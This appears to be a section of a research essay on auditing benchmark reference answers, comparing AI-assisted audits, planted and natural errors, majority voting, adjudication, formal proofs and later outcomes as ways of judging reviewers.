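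In an AI-led review of the benchmark tasks that the AI filter had flagged, the agents and the researcher judged 200 to be broken. The engineers reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 to be broken. They were much more likely to report tests that checked too little to catch an incomplete fix. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so nobody knows how many faults it missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

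AI-assisted audits have corrected expert work elsewhere too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks? (2026)* reports that an AI auditor found 12 defects in a set of scientific tasks, and the set's developers confirmed all of them. On a second set, the auditor exactly matched 83.3% of the revisions that experts had made independently. Auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15, although experts still had to check the findings.

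These audits suggest that an expert with AI help can find errors that several unaided experts missed. But the comparison isn't fair, because the auditors could build on the earlier work and, for SWE-bench Verified, had more people review each problem.

Bad reference answers can also have causes other than expert error. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks (2025)*, human inspection found that about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid. The paper's proportions imply that one question was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer, and the other 28 had problems with the automated marking.

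An AI reviewer can also match a wrong reference answer because it saw that answer in training. This may explain why one model in Land's analysis agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. OpenAI likewise found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 programming tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and that it had learned details of the published solutions.

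All of these audits cover mathematics, science or code, where an auditor can often rerun a calculation or a program. Without similar audits of the medical and legal studies in earlier sections, we can't say whether their reference answers are better or worse.

### Are planted errors easier to find?

Planting errors avoids much of the circularity, because no panel has to find them. But planted errors may be unlike the ones that people and AI systems make naturally.

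The best comparison comes from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tested whether 12 AI models could tell if code for computer chips met its specification. For 42 designs, the models reviewed a correct version, a version with a real bug written by an AI model, and a version in which a program had planted a bug by changing a single operation. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. Planted bugs may be easier to spot because they change one visible symbol, whereas an AI-written bug sits in code that the model generated to look right.

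Other comparisons are looser, because the planted and natural errors came from different material or the reviewers differed:

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Natural errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 12 AI models checking chip designs | 98% | 94% |
| People checking spreadsheets | 50–80% in earlier studies | 56% |
| Software checking spreadsheets | 27–84% in earlier studies | 0.5% |
| Automated checks on answers from a database | 70–90% for checks by an AI judge | 44% |

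The spreadsheet figures come from *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010), which used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 real errors made by business students. Other students found 56% of these errors, which is within the usual range for planted errors. Two checking programs usefully flagged almost none of them.

Planted errors can therefore change which type of reviewer looks better. In one earlier study with planted errors, people found 37% and software found 27%. With natural errors, the software was nearly useless. Aurigemma and Panko suggest that earlier researchers had mostly planted the kinds of error that the programs were built to find. In their own set, 84% of the errors were planning mistakes, in which the student correctly typed the wrong formula. People found only 48% of these planning mistakes, which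 are much like misapplied rules, compared with 69% of typing slips.

The checking programs are old, and the researchers didn't test how well they could map a spreadsheet's structure. In a study of 50 real business spreadsheets, such tools found most of the reported errors, but the inspectors spent only about three hours on each spreadsheet and may have missed subtler errors.

The last row of the table comes from *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right? (2026)*, which tested a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds doubtful answers. The planted-error figures overstate how well the system catches errors, because it was already withholding a third or more of the same answers before anyone altered them.

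By contrast, McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble catching the bugs contractors planted for CriticGPT than the natural ones. But the contractors had tried to make their bugs subtle, and the natural bugs were all ones that an earlier rater had noticed. Mahmud avoided that selection bias by using simulations to identify the real bugs.

Errors planted by a simple substitution are probably easier to catch, though planted errors in general aren't always. This is a reason for caution about MEDEC's hospital notes, where students swapped one medical term for another.

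The mix of errors matters as well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work? (2026)*, which planted 100 errors in research papers, proposes weighting each type by how often it occurs naturally:

expected detection rate = sum of (share of natural errors of each type × detection rate for that type)

A reviewer who catches 90% of arithmetic errors and 30% of misapplied rules scores 60% if the experimenter plants equal numbers of both. If nine in ten natural errors are misapplied rules, she would catch 36% of natural errors on average. Weighting her score by the natural mix of errors could correct for this, but nobody knows that mix for research papers, and weighting doesn't help if the planted errors of a given type are easier to catch than natural ones.

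Some planted errors may also not be errors. Mahmud removed six of 120 pairs of chip designs because the supposedly faulty version worked as specified and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. In most of those cases, the models had correctly disagreed with the reference answer.

As in the MEDEC test, some reviewers in Mahmud's test flagged the right item for the wrong reason. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual fault in only 41%.

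### Votes, adjudication, proof and outcomes

Where researchers can't plant errors, they often take a majority vote, as with the three law students who audited each default judgment. If each of three voters is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, then:

probability that the majority is right = *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*)

Majority voting works well for careless slips but badly for exceptions that most people don't know. If three people vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But on a case where a familiar rule misleads most people, each voter might have only a 40% chance of being right. The majority would then be right about 35% of the time, which is worse than one voter.

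Majority voting does little when the voters make the same mistakes. Mahmud had three AI models judge each design five times. Each model gave the same verdict all five times for 93% to 94% of the designs, and taking the majority verdict did not improve any of the three models' results.

Sometimes the graders reach no majority. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three specialists graded photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes, and the researchers discarded any eye that received three different grades. Discarding such cases can make a test easier, because disagreement tends to be more common in serious cases. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* reports a Polish study of 335 screening visits. All three specialists agreed on the grades for only two of the 36 patients with more than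 mild disease. The specialists had no special training in grading, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Adjudication, in which a further expert settles disagreements, keeps those cases in the test, but nobody re-examines the cases on which the first reviewers agreed. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* used the shared grade as the reference answer when the AI and the local grader agreed on an image that hadn't gone to adjudication. Suppose the AI and the grader are each wrong on ten images out of 100, and they make the same mistake on four. Even if the adjudicator settles every disagreement correctly, both score 94% instead of 90%, and a third reviewer who grades those four correctly loses four points. The adjudicator should therefore also see a sample of the agreed cases, without knowing what anyone else decided.

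Mathematicians don't need a vote on whether a proof is correct if it is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that three were withdrawn, all from the group without Lean proofs. But a checked proof is only useful if the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Epoch AI used AI to write 18 of the formal statements for a set of 68 problems, and warns that there may be errors. Likewise, a program can prove that 26 is below a label's limit of 30, but not that the limit is right for a patient whose illnesses the label doesn't cover.

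Later outcomes don't depend on what experts believed at the time, but they are much less reliable for judging misapplied rules than for judging diagnoses. They work fairly well for diagnosis because a hospital may eventually confirm a rare disease that earlier doctors missed. But a patient who keeps taking metformin at an eGFR of 26 may never develop lactic acidosis. If a study scored reviewers by her outcome, the pharmacist who flagged the error would appear to have raised a false alarm. If her doctor follows the pharmacist's advice and stops the drug, nobody will learn whether it would have harmed her.
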